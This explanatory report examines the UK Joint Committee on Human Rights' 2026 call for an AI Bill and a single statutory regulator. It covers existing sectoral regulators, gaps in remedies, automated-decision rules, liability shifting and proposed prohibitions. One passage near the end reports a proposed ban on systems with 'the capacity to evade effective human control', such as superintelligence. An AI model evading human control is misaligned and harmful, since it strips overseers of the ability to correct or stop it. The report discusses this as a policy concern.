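# The case for a statutory AI regulator in the UK: the Joint Committee on Human Rights' 2026 proposal

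## How the UK regulates AI and how the committee came to examine it

On 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called on the government, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, to introduce a dedicated artificial intelligence (AI) Bill. The committee also wants a single statutory AI regulator, an independent public body that Parliament would create by law and give powers to hold AI companies to account.

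The UK has no statutory AI regulator. It leaves AI to regulators that Parliament created for other purposes, each of which deals with AI only within its own field. The committee thinks this arrangement fails to protect people's rights, but ministers have so far kept it.

The committee took its definition of AI from the House of Commons Library, which uses the term for technologies that perform functions people usually associate with human thinking, such as reasoning and learning. This broad definition covers email spam filters as well as foundation models, the large general models on which companies build many different products. A developer is an organisation that designs, trains or supplies an AI system, and a deployer is one that uses it, such as an employer or a police force. Much of the dispute over a new regulator is about which of the two the law should cover.

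### The committee and what its reports can do

The committee has up to six members from the House of Commons and six from the House of Lords. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' page *Human Rights (Joint Committee)*, it examines human rights matters in the UK and checks every government Bill for compatibility with human rights. It does not take up individual cases. When the report came out, Labour, the governing party, held six of the twelve seats, the Conservatives three and the Liberal Democrats two. Lord Alton of Liverpool, a crossbencher (a peer who sits with no party), held the last. The chair, Alex Sobel, is a Labour MP and argued publicly for the new regulator, so support for the proposal was not limited to the government's opponents.

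The committee can require people to hand over documents, question witnesses and appoint specialist advisers. It cannot make law, and its reports do not bind the government. Parliament expects the government to reply within two months, in this case by mid-November 2026. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that this deadline passed with no commitments from ministers. The government controls most of the time the Commons spends on legislation, so a Bill of this size has little chance of passing unless ministers take it up.

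### From the White Paper to the King's Speech

The present system goes back to 29 March 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a White Paper, a statement of policy that ministers often issue before they legislate. In the UK government's *AI regulation* (2023) they promised a framework that would be "proportionate, future-proof and pro-innovation", and invited comments until June. The framework rests on five principles, which the law firm Macfarlanes lists. In plain terms they come to this:

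- Safety, security and robustness: an AI system should work reliably and withstand attack.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and how the system reaches its results.
- Fairness: AI should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's legal rights.
- Accountability and governance: someone identifiable should answer for what the system does.
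- Contestability and redress: a person whom an AI decision harms should be able to challenge it and obtain a remedy.

The government sets out the principles, and each existing regulator interprets them for its own sector, decides which matter most there, and applies them through guidance or its existing legal powers. Ministers did not define AI, because there was no agreed definition, and left regulators to decide what counts as AI in their own contexts. Freshfields, another law firm, understood the government to want regulators to use lighter measures such as guidance first and to concentrate on high-risk uses.

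A principle of this kind adds nothing to a regulator's legal powers. A regulator that thinks a recruitment tool is unfair can take enforcement action only if the tool breaks a law it already enforces, such as a ban on discrimination. Otherwise, the regulator can only give advice based on the fairness principle.

Ministers initially chose not to put the principles into statute. Freshfields explained that they expected to add a legal duty later, requiring regulators to pay "due regard" to the principles, unless experience showed that legislation was unnecessary. Such a duty would require regulators to consider the principles seriously, but not to reach any particular result. A year later, the UK government's *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (February 2024) still described the principles as voluntary and left regulators to decide how to consider them. A letter from the UK government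 to the competition regulator described the framework as "non-statutory for the time being".

That letter was one of a batch. In February 2024 ministers wrote to thirteen regulators and asked each to publish its plans for AI by 30 April. They wanted to know what steps the regulator was taking, what risks it saw in its sector, and how its present capability compared with what it needed. The replies, which the government collected in the UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024), came from:

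- four regulators of finance, competition and legal services: the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Legal Services Board;
- the Health and Safety Executive, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the medicines regulator MHRA;
- Ofcom for communications and Ofgem for energy;
- Ofsted, which inspects schools and children's services, and Ofqual, which oversees examinations;
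- the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), whose remits cut across the economy.

The government also offered £10 million to build up regulators' AI skills, and money for a pilot advice service for companies. It proposed a steering committee to oversee the framework. None of the thirteen regulators has AI as its main business, and none specialises in policing or the benefits system, although public bodies already use AI in both. The ICO and the EHRC regulate its use in those areas alongside their other work.

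Labour won the general election of July 2024, and many observers expected it to legislate on AI. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, followed on 17 July. The King said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developing the most powerful AI models. Euronews (2024) pointed out that this stopped short of the broad Bill, similar to the European Union's AI Act, that people had predicted. UKTN (2024), a technology news site, also found no explicit commitment to a Bill, but took the wording as a move away from the Conservatives' wait-and-see policy.

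No Bill followed. In October 2025 a witness told the UK Parliament that the promised consultation was rumoured to have slipped into the new year. Ministers had by then said the Bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", and the witness expected it to be too narrow to deal with the effects of systems such as ChatGPT. The following June Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, opened a Lords debate on whether the country needed an AI Bill covering all sectors. He said it did, according to Hansard's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026).

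In 2024, ministers promised a law on the handful of companies that build the most powerful AI models. That law need not cover an employer's software for sifting job applications or a prison's software for profiling inmates, and uses like these are at the centre of the committee's report. The journalist Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, is therefore only partly right to describe the committee's central demand as something ministers had already promised, because they could keep that promise in full without introducing most of the committee's Bill.

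### The regulators and the laws they enforce

The principles have no legal force of their own, so any legal protection people have against harmful AI comes from older, more general laws, four of which matter most here. On 4 February 2026, representatives of the three regulators most closely concerned explained their roles under these laws to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, as recorded in its *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026).

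The Human Rights Act 1998 lets people rely in UK courts on rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, such as the rights to privacy and a fair trial. It applies to public bodies but not private companies, so someone whose face the police scan in the street can invoke it against them, while a worker cannot invoke it directly against a private employer. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the committee that other laws protect human rights in the private sector, with equality law protecting people from discrimination and data protection law giving effect to the right to privacy.

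The EHRC oversees equality law across England, Scotland and Wales. It is also the official human rights body for England and Wales, and for Scotland on matters that remain with the UK Parliament. Its stronger enforcement powers come from the Equality Act 2010, which forbids public and private employers and service providers from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and disability. Under the Act's public sector equality duty, public bodies must also have due regard, when they make decisions, to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. A council that plans to use AI to assess benefit claims must therefore consider beforehand how the system will affect different groups. A private company that carries out no public functions has no equivalent duty, though it still breaks the law if it discriminates.

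The ICO enforces data protection law, chiefly the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. William Malcolm, one of its executive directors, told the committee that the ICO's remit covers any processing of personal data in making or using AI, from training a model to running a health app on a phone, and so includes developers as well as deployers. Organisations must assess the risks of what they do with the data and consult the ICO where the risk is high. The law also contains specific safeguards for decisions that machines make about people. The more recent Data (Use and Access) Act lets the ICO demand technical reports and compel witnesses. Malcolm considered these powers sufficient, but only for harms that involve personal data. He also admitted that the law sometimes fits the technology poorly.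 For instance, a person may have a right to have data deleted, but it cannot be removed from a trained model, so regulators have to decide which filters or blocks would be acceptable instead.

Ofcom regulates communications, including broadcasting, post and online safety. It enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social media platforms, search engines and similar services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content, while respecting freedom of expression and privacy. Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, said that Ofcom deals with particular uses of AI, and only in the sectors Parliament has given it. Some chatbots and image generators are not clearly covered by the Act. Breeze could not immediately think of an issue that none of the three regulators covers, but he described cases in a "fuzzy, grey edge" around Ofcom's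 remit.

Suppose a private firm buys software that ranks job applicants, and the software marks down women. The Equality Act applies to the firm as an employer, and the EHRC may act. Data protection law applies because applications contain personal data, so the ICO may act too. The Human Rights Act does not bind the firm, and the Online Safety Act does not apply. If a government department had bought the same software, the Human Rights Act and the public sector equality duty would also apply. The applicant, who may not know that software did the ranking, has to work out which of these routes is open.

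The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models under voluntary agreements with developers. It has no statutory powers, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights noted in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). It therefore has no legal power of its own to make a developer hand over a model or hold back a release, even if its tests produce alarming results.

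### The inquiry

The committee took up the subject in the summer of 2025, while ministers' promised Bill was still pending. It held a first hearing on 2 July and formally opened the inquiry on 25 July to find out how adequately existing law protected human rights from AI. Other parliamentary committees had already studied AI in weapons, the justice system and science policy. The Joint Committee on Human Rights thought itself well placed to add to their work because AI is a general-purpose technology and the committee's remit covers every department. It concentrated on three rights: equality and non-discrimination, privacy, and an effective remedy for people whose rights have been breached.

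The deadline for written evidence was 5 September 2025, and the committee received more than 70 submissions. It questioned academics, campaigners, lawyers, entrepreneurs, regulators and technology companies across ten oral sessions. Google's global head of human rights appeared in January 2026. Executives from Meta and Microsoft appeared on the afternoon of 25 February, before Kanishka Narayan, who was the junior minister responsible for AI at the time. Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham who works on law, ethics and computing, served as special adviser.

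The committee discussed a new regulator well before its report. At the February session with the regulators, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member, said the committee had received "a high volume of evidence" in favour of an AI-specific body, and Lord Alton, who was chairing, told the witnesses the committee was interested in a single regulator. The volume of evidence is a weak guide to wider opinion, because people choose whether to answer an open call, and those who want change have more reason to write.

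The report came out more than six months after the last of these hearings. In that time a new Prime Minister took office, and on 20 July 2026 Narayan became Minister of State for AI with a right to attend Cabinet. The committee was encouraged that the same minister now had a more senior role, and judged that its evidence was still relevant. It also acknowledged that there had been many high-profile developments since it stopped taking evidence, and that it might have to return to the subject.

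The committee agreed the text of its report on 9 September. According to Rijo, ten of the twelve members were present, Lord Alton chaired, and the report contains 20 recommendations and 39 conclusions. Select committees can adopt a report by majority, and a member who objects can force a vote, which the formal minutes then record. The committee's agreement does not by itself show that all ten members backed every recommendation, including the one for a new regulator.

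## The committee's criticism of the present system

Much of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' criticism is about timing. Before anyone uses an AI system, its developer has made many of the choices that decide whether it will treat people fairly. Most UK law applies only once the system is in use, and often only after it has harmed someone. The committee's report therefore discusses the problems in the order of a system's life, from design through use to what happens afterwards.

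### Before an AI system is in use

David Leslie, professor of ethics, technology and society at Queen Mary University of London, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in July 2025 that an AI system results from a long series of human decisions. Its designers choose what problem to solve, which measure will stand for success and how to test the result. Suppose a company wants software that identifies good employees. It cannot measure "good" directly, so it uses length of service. If women left the company sooner because managers treated them badly, the software may learn to rate women lower, although nobody intended it to.

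Testing can miss bias if a developer looks only at overall accuracy. Leslie gave the example of a system that is 80% accurate overall but might be 98% accurate for one group of people and 40% accurate for another, which can happen if the second group makes up about three in ten of the people tested. Leslie thought it almost impossible to deal with bias effectively in the enormous datasets behind generative AI, because a stereotype comes from patterns across the whole dataset rather than from any one item that someone could delete.

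Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that the UK has very few rules on developing, adapting, hosting, selling or buying AI, except in safety fields such as medicine. Ellen Lefley, a senior lawyer at the law reform charity JUSTICE, drew a comparison with knife law, which bans the manufacture of some knives, restricts who may buy others, and punishes people who threaten or injure someone with one. She wanted AI law to divide responsibility along the supply chain in the same way.

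The minister's evidence largely supports this description. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti asked the minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether organisations had to meet any conditions before deploying AI, such as carrying out an impact assessment. Narayan told the committee that he had no single answer across all the laws involved, and that in most areas regulators check compliance after release. He defended this approach by saying that existing laws apply to AI as they do to any other technology, and that government regulates better when it focuses on specific harms.

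Developers are not exempt from those laws. Narayan said that they have duties under data protection law and face a specific criminal liability over models that can create child sexual abuse material. The summary of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' report says the law "does not target those who actually create and shape the systems". That is fair only if it means that few laws are written with developers in mind. Leslie also thought that enforcement was part of the problem, and called it a scandal that the UK had not enforced its existing data protection, intellectual property and competition law. A new Act would not by itself improve enforcement.

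### Opacity and the right to a remedy

The committee concentrated on three rights, one of which is the right to an effective remedy. To obtain a remedy, someone harmed by an AI system has to find out that AI was involved, show that it caused the harm, work out who is responsible and then pay for a claim. The committee believes that many people never find out that AI was involved.

Louise Hooper, a barrister at Garden Court Chambers, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in December 2025 that a person's right to know about an algorithm depends on the type of data it uses, not on the use of an algorithm itself. Lefley added that people have a right to information when a machine takes a decision alone, but not when AI contributes to a human's decision. Government policy requires departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools, but Hooper said the records were incomplete and wanted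 Parliament to make the requirement law. When the committee published its report, Alex Sobel said the report was fundamentally about making sure individuals know when AI plays a part in decisions that affect them.

Someone who does know still has to prove what went wrong. The committee describes AI systems as a "black box", which covers two problems. Sometimes nobody, including the developer, can fully explain why a model gave a particular answer. Often the developer could explain a good deal, such as what data it used and which groups it tested the system on, but has not told anyone. Legislation can require developers to record and disclose their choices, even if it cannot make a model easy to explain. Leslie thought this was the easiest gap to close because the rule would apply to how people design technology and would not have to describe the technology itself.

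Ravi Naik, legal director of the law firm AWO, disagreed that it would be easy, because a regulator and a member of the public need different information, and a claimant who gets information still has to persuade a regulator or a court to act. He agreed that developers could disclose more, and said companies often plead trade secrets as a "smokescreen" even though the models concerned are publicly available. Hooper pointed out that courts already deal with confidential material in side hearings, so commercial secrecy is a weak reason for telling claimants nothing.

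The number of companies involved makes it harder still to trace a cause. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) lists data providers, foundation model developers, application developers, integrators and deployers, any of which may have influenced an output. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* proposed helping victims of algorithmic discrimination with a "reverse burden of proof", under which the other side would have to show that it had not discriminated. Equality law already shifts the burden to the employer once a claimant proves facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, but a job applicant who has seen only a rejection email has few such facts to offer.

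Naik said that suing a private company to uphold one's rights could cost a seven-figure sum. Even if his firm worked for nothing, the client would risk having to pay the other side's costs. This probably applies more to major court cases against technology companies than to AI disputes in general. A job applicant who claims discrimination, for example, would normally go to an employment tribunal, where the loser does not usually pay the winner's costs.

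AWO had also examined the problem for the Ada Lovelace Institute by applying existing law to four hypothetical uses of AI. Naik showed the committee a table that marked realistic legal protection in green and its absence in red, and there was much more red than green. Birtwistle cited an AWO analysis, apparently the same one, as finding that the mechanisms for enforcing data and human rights would fail most people in most cases. The study is a reasoned legal opinion about what would happen in hypothetical cases, so it does not measure how many real people have lost a remedy.

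Lord Murray of Blidworth, a Conservative member, asked the minister, Narayan, whether the present arrangements were good enough. Narayan listed court claims for breach of contract or for civil wrongs such as negligence, complaints to the ICO, the reporting routes under the Online Safety Act, and employment claims. He accepted that some of these work much better than others. The law therefore offers some remedies, but none of these routes is much use to a person who does not know that AI was involved.

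### Why a human in the loop is not enough

Organisations often respond to concerns about AI by keeping a "human in the loop", a person who checks the system's output before anyone acts on it. The committee lists the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections, and its witnesses gave several reasons to doubt that a human check is enough.

One concern is that people may simply accept an AI system's output. Lefley said AI had a "veneer of neutrality" that was very tempting to public services short of resources. Leslie warned that people could become "overcompliant" with a system's recommendations. He was discussing the everyday use of language models, so applying his warning to a benefits officer or a recruiter is an inference, though a plausible one.

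Even a conscientious reviewer may also be unable to check an AI system's answer. Kevin Fong, a consultant anaesthetist and broadcaster, described the machine that records a patient's heartbeat and suggests what might be wrong. Doctors remain responsible for the diagnosis because they are trained to understand the technology and interpret the trace themselves. Fong said some AI systems do not explicitly explain how they reach an answer, and he did not know how to divide responsibility when a doctor relies on one. A recruiter given a score of 43 out of 100 without reasons is in a similar position.

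Janis Wong, a policy adviser at the Law Society, said that decisions could seem broadly free of bias individually but form a discriminatory pattern across a group. A caseworker who reviews 20 files a week will not see that a system flags one ethnic group twice as often as another across 100,000 files. Finding that pattern requires collecting and comparing everyone's results, which the person checking each file usually cannot do.

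Human involvement in a decision can reduce the legal protection of the person it affects. The special rules in data protection law cover decisions that are "solely automated". *Humans in the lead* (2026), a Shoosmiths report for London Councils, explains that human review helps determine whether a decision falls into that category. If someone is meaningfully involved, the safeguards in the special rules, including the right to information that Lefley described, no longer apply.

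Under the law, a token human check does not stop a decision from counting as solely automated. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* quotes the ICO's finding that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions, and need more safeguards than they seem to have. A rejected applicant cannot easily tell whether a human review was real or token.

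### What the 2025 Act changed

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on solely automated decisions. Previously, an organisation could leave a decision with legal or similarly serious effects entirely to a machine only if the person affected had explicitly consented, the decision was necessary for a contract, or another law authorised it. Under the Act, restrictions of this kind remain only for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or religion. Wong told the committee that for other data, an organisation no longer needs the person's consent and can rely on another lawful ground, such as its legitimate interests.

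Under the old rules, an employer could let software reject job applicants without human involvement only if an exception applied. It can now do so on an ordinary lawful ground, provided that the software uses no sensitive data and the employer supplies the safeguards the Act requires.

Baroness Chakrabarti told Narayan that the Act had removed most of the earlier restrictions, and asked whether he was satisfied with the protection of human rights "despite that deregulation". Narayan denied that the Act had removed any rights. He said the government had kept the protections that apply wherever organisations automate decisions, because it had not wanted to prescribe in legislation where they could do so. Organisations must still tell people about a solely automated decision, allow them to contest it and provide human intervention. The Act also entitles people to make representations about the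 decision.

Chakrabarti and Narayan were each right about a different part of the Act. It removed limits on when organisations may automate decisions, but kept people's rights to contest a decision already made about them and to ask for a human. The old limits protected even people who knew nothing about them, because they stopped an organisation from automating the decision at all. The remaining rights help only those who notice what has happened and object.

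The minister's defence therefore depends on how well the safeguards work in practice, and he acknowledged that much would depend on the quality of enforcement. When Lord Murray asked how anyone monitored the four safeguards, Narayan could not say and promised to write to the committee. Hooper said campaigners would think the Act had weakened protection. Birtwistle expected problems with redress to grow as more organisations automated their decisions. His prediction is reasonable, but he gave no figures for the Act's effects.

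### How developers pass liability to deployers

The committee says large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. It argues that these deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and are not in the best position to spot risks or prevent harm.

Part of the explanation is that the law applies to the organisation using an AI system. The Equality Act holds an employer liable for using biased ranking software even if the fault lies in a foundation model that another company trained. The government took the same position in its written evidence, saying that organisations deploying AI "remain accountable for discriminatory outputs". Birtwistle said that deployers cannot audit the underlying model for bias and may lack the technical knowledge to understand it.

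The employer can try to recover its loss from the supplier, but how much it recovers depends largely on their contract. Hooper said that the law mostly leaves businesses to work out reasonable terms between themselves. Suppose a tribunal awards an applicant £30,000 because ranking software discriminated against her, and the supplier's standard terms limit its liability to the annual fee of £5,000. The employer then bears at least £25,000 itself. The supplier's contract with the foundation model's developer may contain a similar limit, in which case the developer pays little or nothing. A court can sometimes strike out an unreasonable limit in standard terms, but the employer would have to bring a case.

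The contract between employer and supplier does not stop the applicant from suing the developer directly, but she may have little chance of success. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a legal statement on how the private law of England and Wales applies to unintended harm from AI. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports the taskforce's finding that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the chain. The more uses a model has, the easier it may be for its developer to argue that it could not have foreseen a particular one.

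The Taskforce is much less worried than the committee about uncertain liability. It concluded that English law can resolve most AI disputes without special legislation. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that when several companies played a part, a court may ask whether one of them "materially contributed" to the damage, without requiring proof that the damage would not have happened without that company. This would help a claimant who cannot isolate a single cause. However, the Taskforce's statement is guidance, and Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that it does not bind anyone.

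Even if the Taskforce is right that courts have rules for deciding who pays, that answers only part of the committee's complaint, because the committee also objects to who ends up paying under those rules. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*, the Taskforce expects contract to be the main way of allocating liability for AI. If so, the outcome will often depend on bargaining power, as the committee fears. Negligence, the main alternative where no contract settles the matter, chiefly covers injury, property damage and some financial losses, and is less suited to discrimination or loss of privacy.

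Hooper also said that insurers in the United States were asking regulators for permission to exclude widespread AI-related liabilities because they could not put a figure on the risk. If the insurers succeed, developers may have no insurance for the risks they pass to their customers. She warned that where the customer is a public body, the taxpayer would have to pay.

This evidence shows how liability can move from developer to deployer, but not how often it does. Hooper described the practice in general terms, without pointing to particular contracts. Not all deployers are in a weak bargaining position. Narayan said that government departments buy software on standardised contracts with strict mandatory clauses.

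The committee's view that developers are better placed to prevent harm is truer of some harms than of others. A developer can test a model for bias before selling it, but the employer decides what score leads to rejection and whether anyone looks at borderline cases. Sarah Kiden, a research fellow at the University of Southampton, told the committee that responsibility can be assigned at every stage, including to the buyer, who can refuse a system that does not meet its requirements. Her approach fits the evidence better than moving all liability back to the developer. Hooper and Lefley also wanted to spread liability along the supply chain.

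### How quickly harm can spread

The committee warns that AI can cause harm very quickly and on a huge scale. Birtwistle explained that this could happen when a bias in a large model passes into the products that other companies build on it. A prejudiced manager affects the people who apply to one firm, while a fault in a model that many recruitment products share could affect applicants to thousands of employers. An applicant rejected because of the fault may meet it again at the next firm.

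Legal remedies mostly deal with one person at a time, so a successful claimant may receive compensation while the system goes on treating everyone else as before. Naik doubted that compensation brings about systemic change. He preferred compliance orders under data protection law, which can require a company to change how it handles someone's data. His firm had sought one against Meta on behalf of a single user. Such an order can do more than compensation, but someone still has to discover the problem and bring the case.

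Lord Murray asked Narayan whether the existing routes to redress could cope with harm on this scale. The minister said he worried that those causing harm would automate faster than those trying to stop it. He called this an ongoing concern and pointed to a new fund to improve regulators' AI capability.

The committee's warning is partly a forecast. Widespread harm is possible because many products share one model, but that fact does not show how likely or serious the harm would be. Sharing a model also means that a developer who corrects it may be able to fix the fault for everyone who depends on it, which no single employer could do. This is a good reason to place duties on developers, even if deployers remain liable for how they use what they buy.

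## The regulator the committee proposed

To address these problems, the committee proposed an AI Bill that would place duties on developers as well as deployers, with a single statutory regulator to enforce them. The committee described what the law should do but, as Rijo points out, did not draft any clauses. Ministers would have to work out much of the detail before Parliament had a Bill to debate.

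### A single, independent, statutory body

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a "single, independent AI oversight body" with a statutory basis. Ministers could replace the five principles of 2023 by publishing a new policy paper, but they would need Parliament's agreement to abolish a statutory regulator or cut its powers.

An independent regulator decides individual cases without instructions from ministers. Independence matters here because government departments, councils and police forces use AI, so the regulator would sometimes have to investigate the state. This independence is limited because ministers usually appoint a regulator's board and control much of its funding. The committee does not say in its summary of the proposals who would appoint the new regulator's board or control its funding.

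The word "single" is harder to interpret. The committee complains that many regulators deal with some AI harms but "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". A new body could solve that problem by taking over the others' AI work, or by co-ordinating them and covering whatever they miss.

The committee's other recommendations fit the co-ordinating role better. For example, it wants to strengthen the UK GDPR's rules on automated decisions, which the ICO enforces. Its summary lists no powers that existing regulators would lose. The ICO, the EHRC and Ofcom would probably go on enforcing their own laws while the new body enforced the AI Act, but this is an inference.

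Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that, if a co-ordinating body existed, Ofcom would be keen for it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. He added that someone would have to settle cases where regulators' remits meet, such as whether a chatbot is for companionship or therapy.

Under this arrangement, a company could answer to several regulators for one product. If recruitment software marked down women, the new body might investigate the developer's testing while the ICO and the EHRC applied the laws they enforce. The Bill would need to specify which regulator leads, whether they can share evidence and whether each can punish the company for the same fault.

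### What the regulator would do

People could bring concerns about AI in any sector to the new body. A job applicant who now has to choose between the ICO, the EHRC and a tribunal would at least know where to start, but the committee's summary does not say how the body should handle her complaint. Existing regulators differ on this. The ICO looks into individual complaints about personal data and tells people the outcome. Ofcom does not settle individual complaints about online safety, but uses them to find services that are failing their users more generally. Neither regulator can award compensation.

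The regulator would also monitor AI harms and risks. If 40 people complained about rejections by 30 employers, all using products built on the same foundation model, no single employer would notice the pattern. A regulator that received all 40 complaints could trace them to the model, but only if it could find out which model each product used. It would therefore need information from companies as well as complaints.

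The regulator would also set codes of practice. According to Rijo, the committee prefers to put broad principles in the Act and leave the detail to codes, which a regulator can update faster than Parliament can amend an Act. The Online Safety Act already works this way. It gives platforms general duties, and Ofcom's codes describe measures that platforms can take to comply. Platforms may use other measures if those also meet the duties.

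Statutory principles with codes beneath them would be much stronger than the present principles, which a company can ignore without breaking any law. They would also move many disputed decisions, such as how much bias testing is enough, from Parliament to the regulator. Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, said the regulator should "set policy", which ministers normally do. The regulator's freedom would depend on how tightly Parliament drafted the principles and whether Parliament kept a right to reject the codes.

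The regulator would set transparency requirements and could punish organisations that broke the rules. Rijo says it could also pull systems off the market. In its summary, the committee refers more generally to sanctions, but objects that existing regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks. That objection is too broad, because developers of higher-risk medical software already need certification before they can sell it. It holds for most software that employers and public bodies use to make decisions about people.

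A power to withdraw AI would work better on software that a company runs on its own servers than on open-weight models. The company can comply by cutting off British customers, but anyone can download an open-weight model's files, and the copies keep working after the developer stops offering them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes such models as difficult to control after release. To withdraw one, the regulator would have to order each deployer to stop using it. With a foundation model, the regulator would also have to consider everyone else who relies on it, since withdrawing the model over a fault in one recruitment product could shut down hundreds of harmless products.

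### What would happen to AISI

AISI has some of the technical skills the new regulator would need, but none of the legal powers. Kanishka Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that AISI assesses models before release, helps developers reduce the risks it finds and often speaks to Ofcom. He presented this work as a complement to regulation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has since pointed out that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee access to a new model before release, or any action when public and company assessments of the model's safety differ.

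The Joint Committee on Human Rights discusses AISI separately, after its proposals for the regulator. The committee's summary of its recommendations describes only AISI's present status. It does not propose merging AISI with the regulator or giving AISI its own powers.

The new regulator would need either its own testers or an agreement with AISI. If it relied on AISI, Parliament would still have to give either the regulator or AISI the right to demand access to a model, because a developer could otherwise refuse tests that a decision depended on. Each regulator has only the powers that Parliament has given it, so putting AISI on a statutory footing would not by itself help the ICO or the EHRC. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) instead gives AISI's voluntary status as the reason why regulators cannot test systems before release.

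AISI also concentrates on the most advanced models and on dangers such as cyberattacks. Software that sifts benefit claims may use much simpler technology and still treat people unfairly. To test it, the regulator would need people who understand discrimination and public administration as well as machine learning.

### Risk tiers and prohibitions

The committee wants the Bill to sort AI systems and models by risk and place heavier duties on those that could do more harm. Low-risk uses would face few requirements; the committee's examples, as reported by Rijo, are planning social events, shopping and simple administrative tasks. The tiers matter because the committee's definition of AI is broad enough to include spam filters, which few people would want a regulator to spend time on.

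A system with one job is easier to assign to a tier than a foundation model, which might power both a shopping assistant and a product that helps social workers decide which families to investigate. If the tier depends on use, the company that builds the social work product has to meet the heavier duties. The model's developer might have very few duties, even though many of the faults could come from the developer's data. The committee wants obligations at every stage of a system's life, so it would probably place some duties on the developer too.

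Parliament would ban some uses of AI outright as incompatible with human rights. Rijo quotes a list that covers subliminal techniques, "emotional inference" (guessing what people feel, for example from their faces or voices) and inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data. Biometric data describes physical features that can identify someone, such as a face or fingerprint. The government would consult the public before settling the details.

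Much depends on what Parliament considers "inappropriate". The police could not use live facial recognition at all if Parliament decided that scanning faces in public was inappropriate, but they could continue under conditions if it objected only to scanning without a good reason. The committee has therefore left some of the most contested questions about AI in public services for the consultation to settle.

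The committee would also ban the development and supply of very powerful AI systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including through "the capacity to evade effective human control". In the passage Rijo quotes, the committee's examples are artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and artificial superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities.

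This wording leaves some doubt about whether the committee wants to ban every system of this kind or only those that carry such a risk. The narrower reading fits the grammar better, and would let a developer build artificial general intelligence if it could show that people would remain in control. Either ban would need a test for when a system is too powerful. A developer may not know what a model can do until after training it, and by then might already have broken a ban on development.

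Sobel had also been working on this question outside the committee, and was due to present an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026, the day before the committee agreed its report. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support the bill, although ministers were exploring narrower national security measures. This part of the committee's proposals therefore has little chance of becoming law soon, even if ministers accept the rest.

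### Approval, due diligence and disclosure

Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need a regulator's approval before anyone could supply or use them. Malcolm and Mary-Ann Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that neither the ICO nor the EHRC has such a power. Even where organisations must consult the ICO, Malcolm said, it has "no veto as such". When Baroness Chakrabarti asked the minister which regulators could block a system, Narayan pointed to the legal conditions for automated decisions. Unlike with prior approval, an organisation judges for itself whether it meets those conditions.

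Rijo reports that approval would come before a system is "provided or deployed". This could mean that the regulator approves a product once, before it goes on sale, or that each organisation also needs permission to use it. If 500 employers bought the same recruitment software, the regulator would make one decision under the first reading and up to 501 under the second. Approving only the product would be quicker, but would not catch an employer who used it in a harmful way.

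The duty of due diligence would apply more widely, to every organisation that designs, develops or deploys a high-risk system. Each would have to take reasonable steps to find and deal with risks before they cause harm. How much it had to do would depend on its role and on how serious the risk was. A developer might have to test its software on different groups of people, while an employer might have to check that the software suited the job and that managers understood its limits.

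The committee suggested the European Union's AI Act as a useful starting point for these duties, with changes to suit the UK. The Act also divides responsibility between suppliers and users of high-risk systems. But the committee asks for more on prior approval than the Act, which does not generally require a regulator's approval. Developers of most high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment, assess their own compliance before selling them.

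The committee also wants organisations to have a duty to disclose when they use AI systems that significantly affect people, and to give "a full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for". This would cover people whom existing safeguards miss because a human made the final decision. The duty would help them most if it applied before or with the decision, while they still had time to object.

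The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants stronger and clearer rules on automated decisions under the UK GDPR. It considers that having a human in the loop is not enough to count as meaningful human involvement. The law already disregards token checks, so the new rules would add most if they specified what meaningful review requires, such as looking at the evidence and having the authority to overturn the result.

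### The Framework Convention

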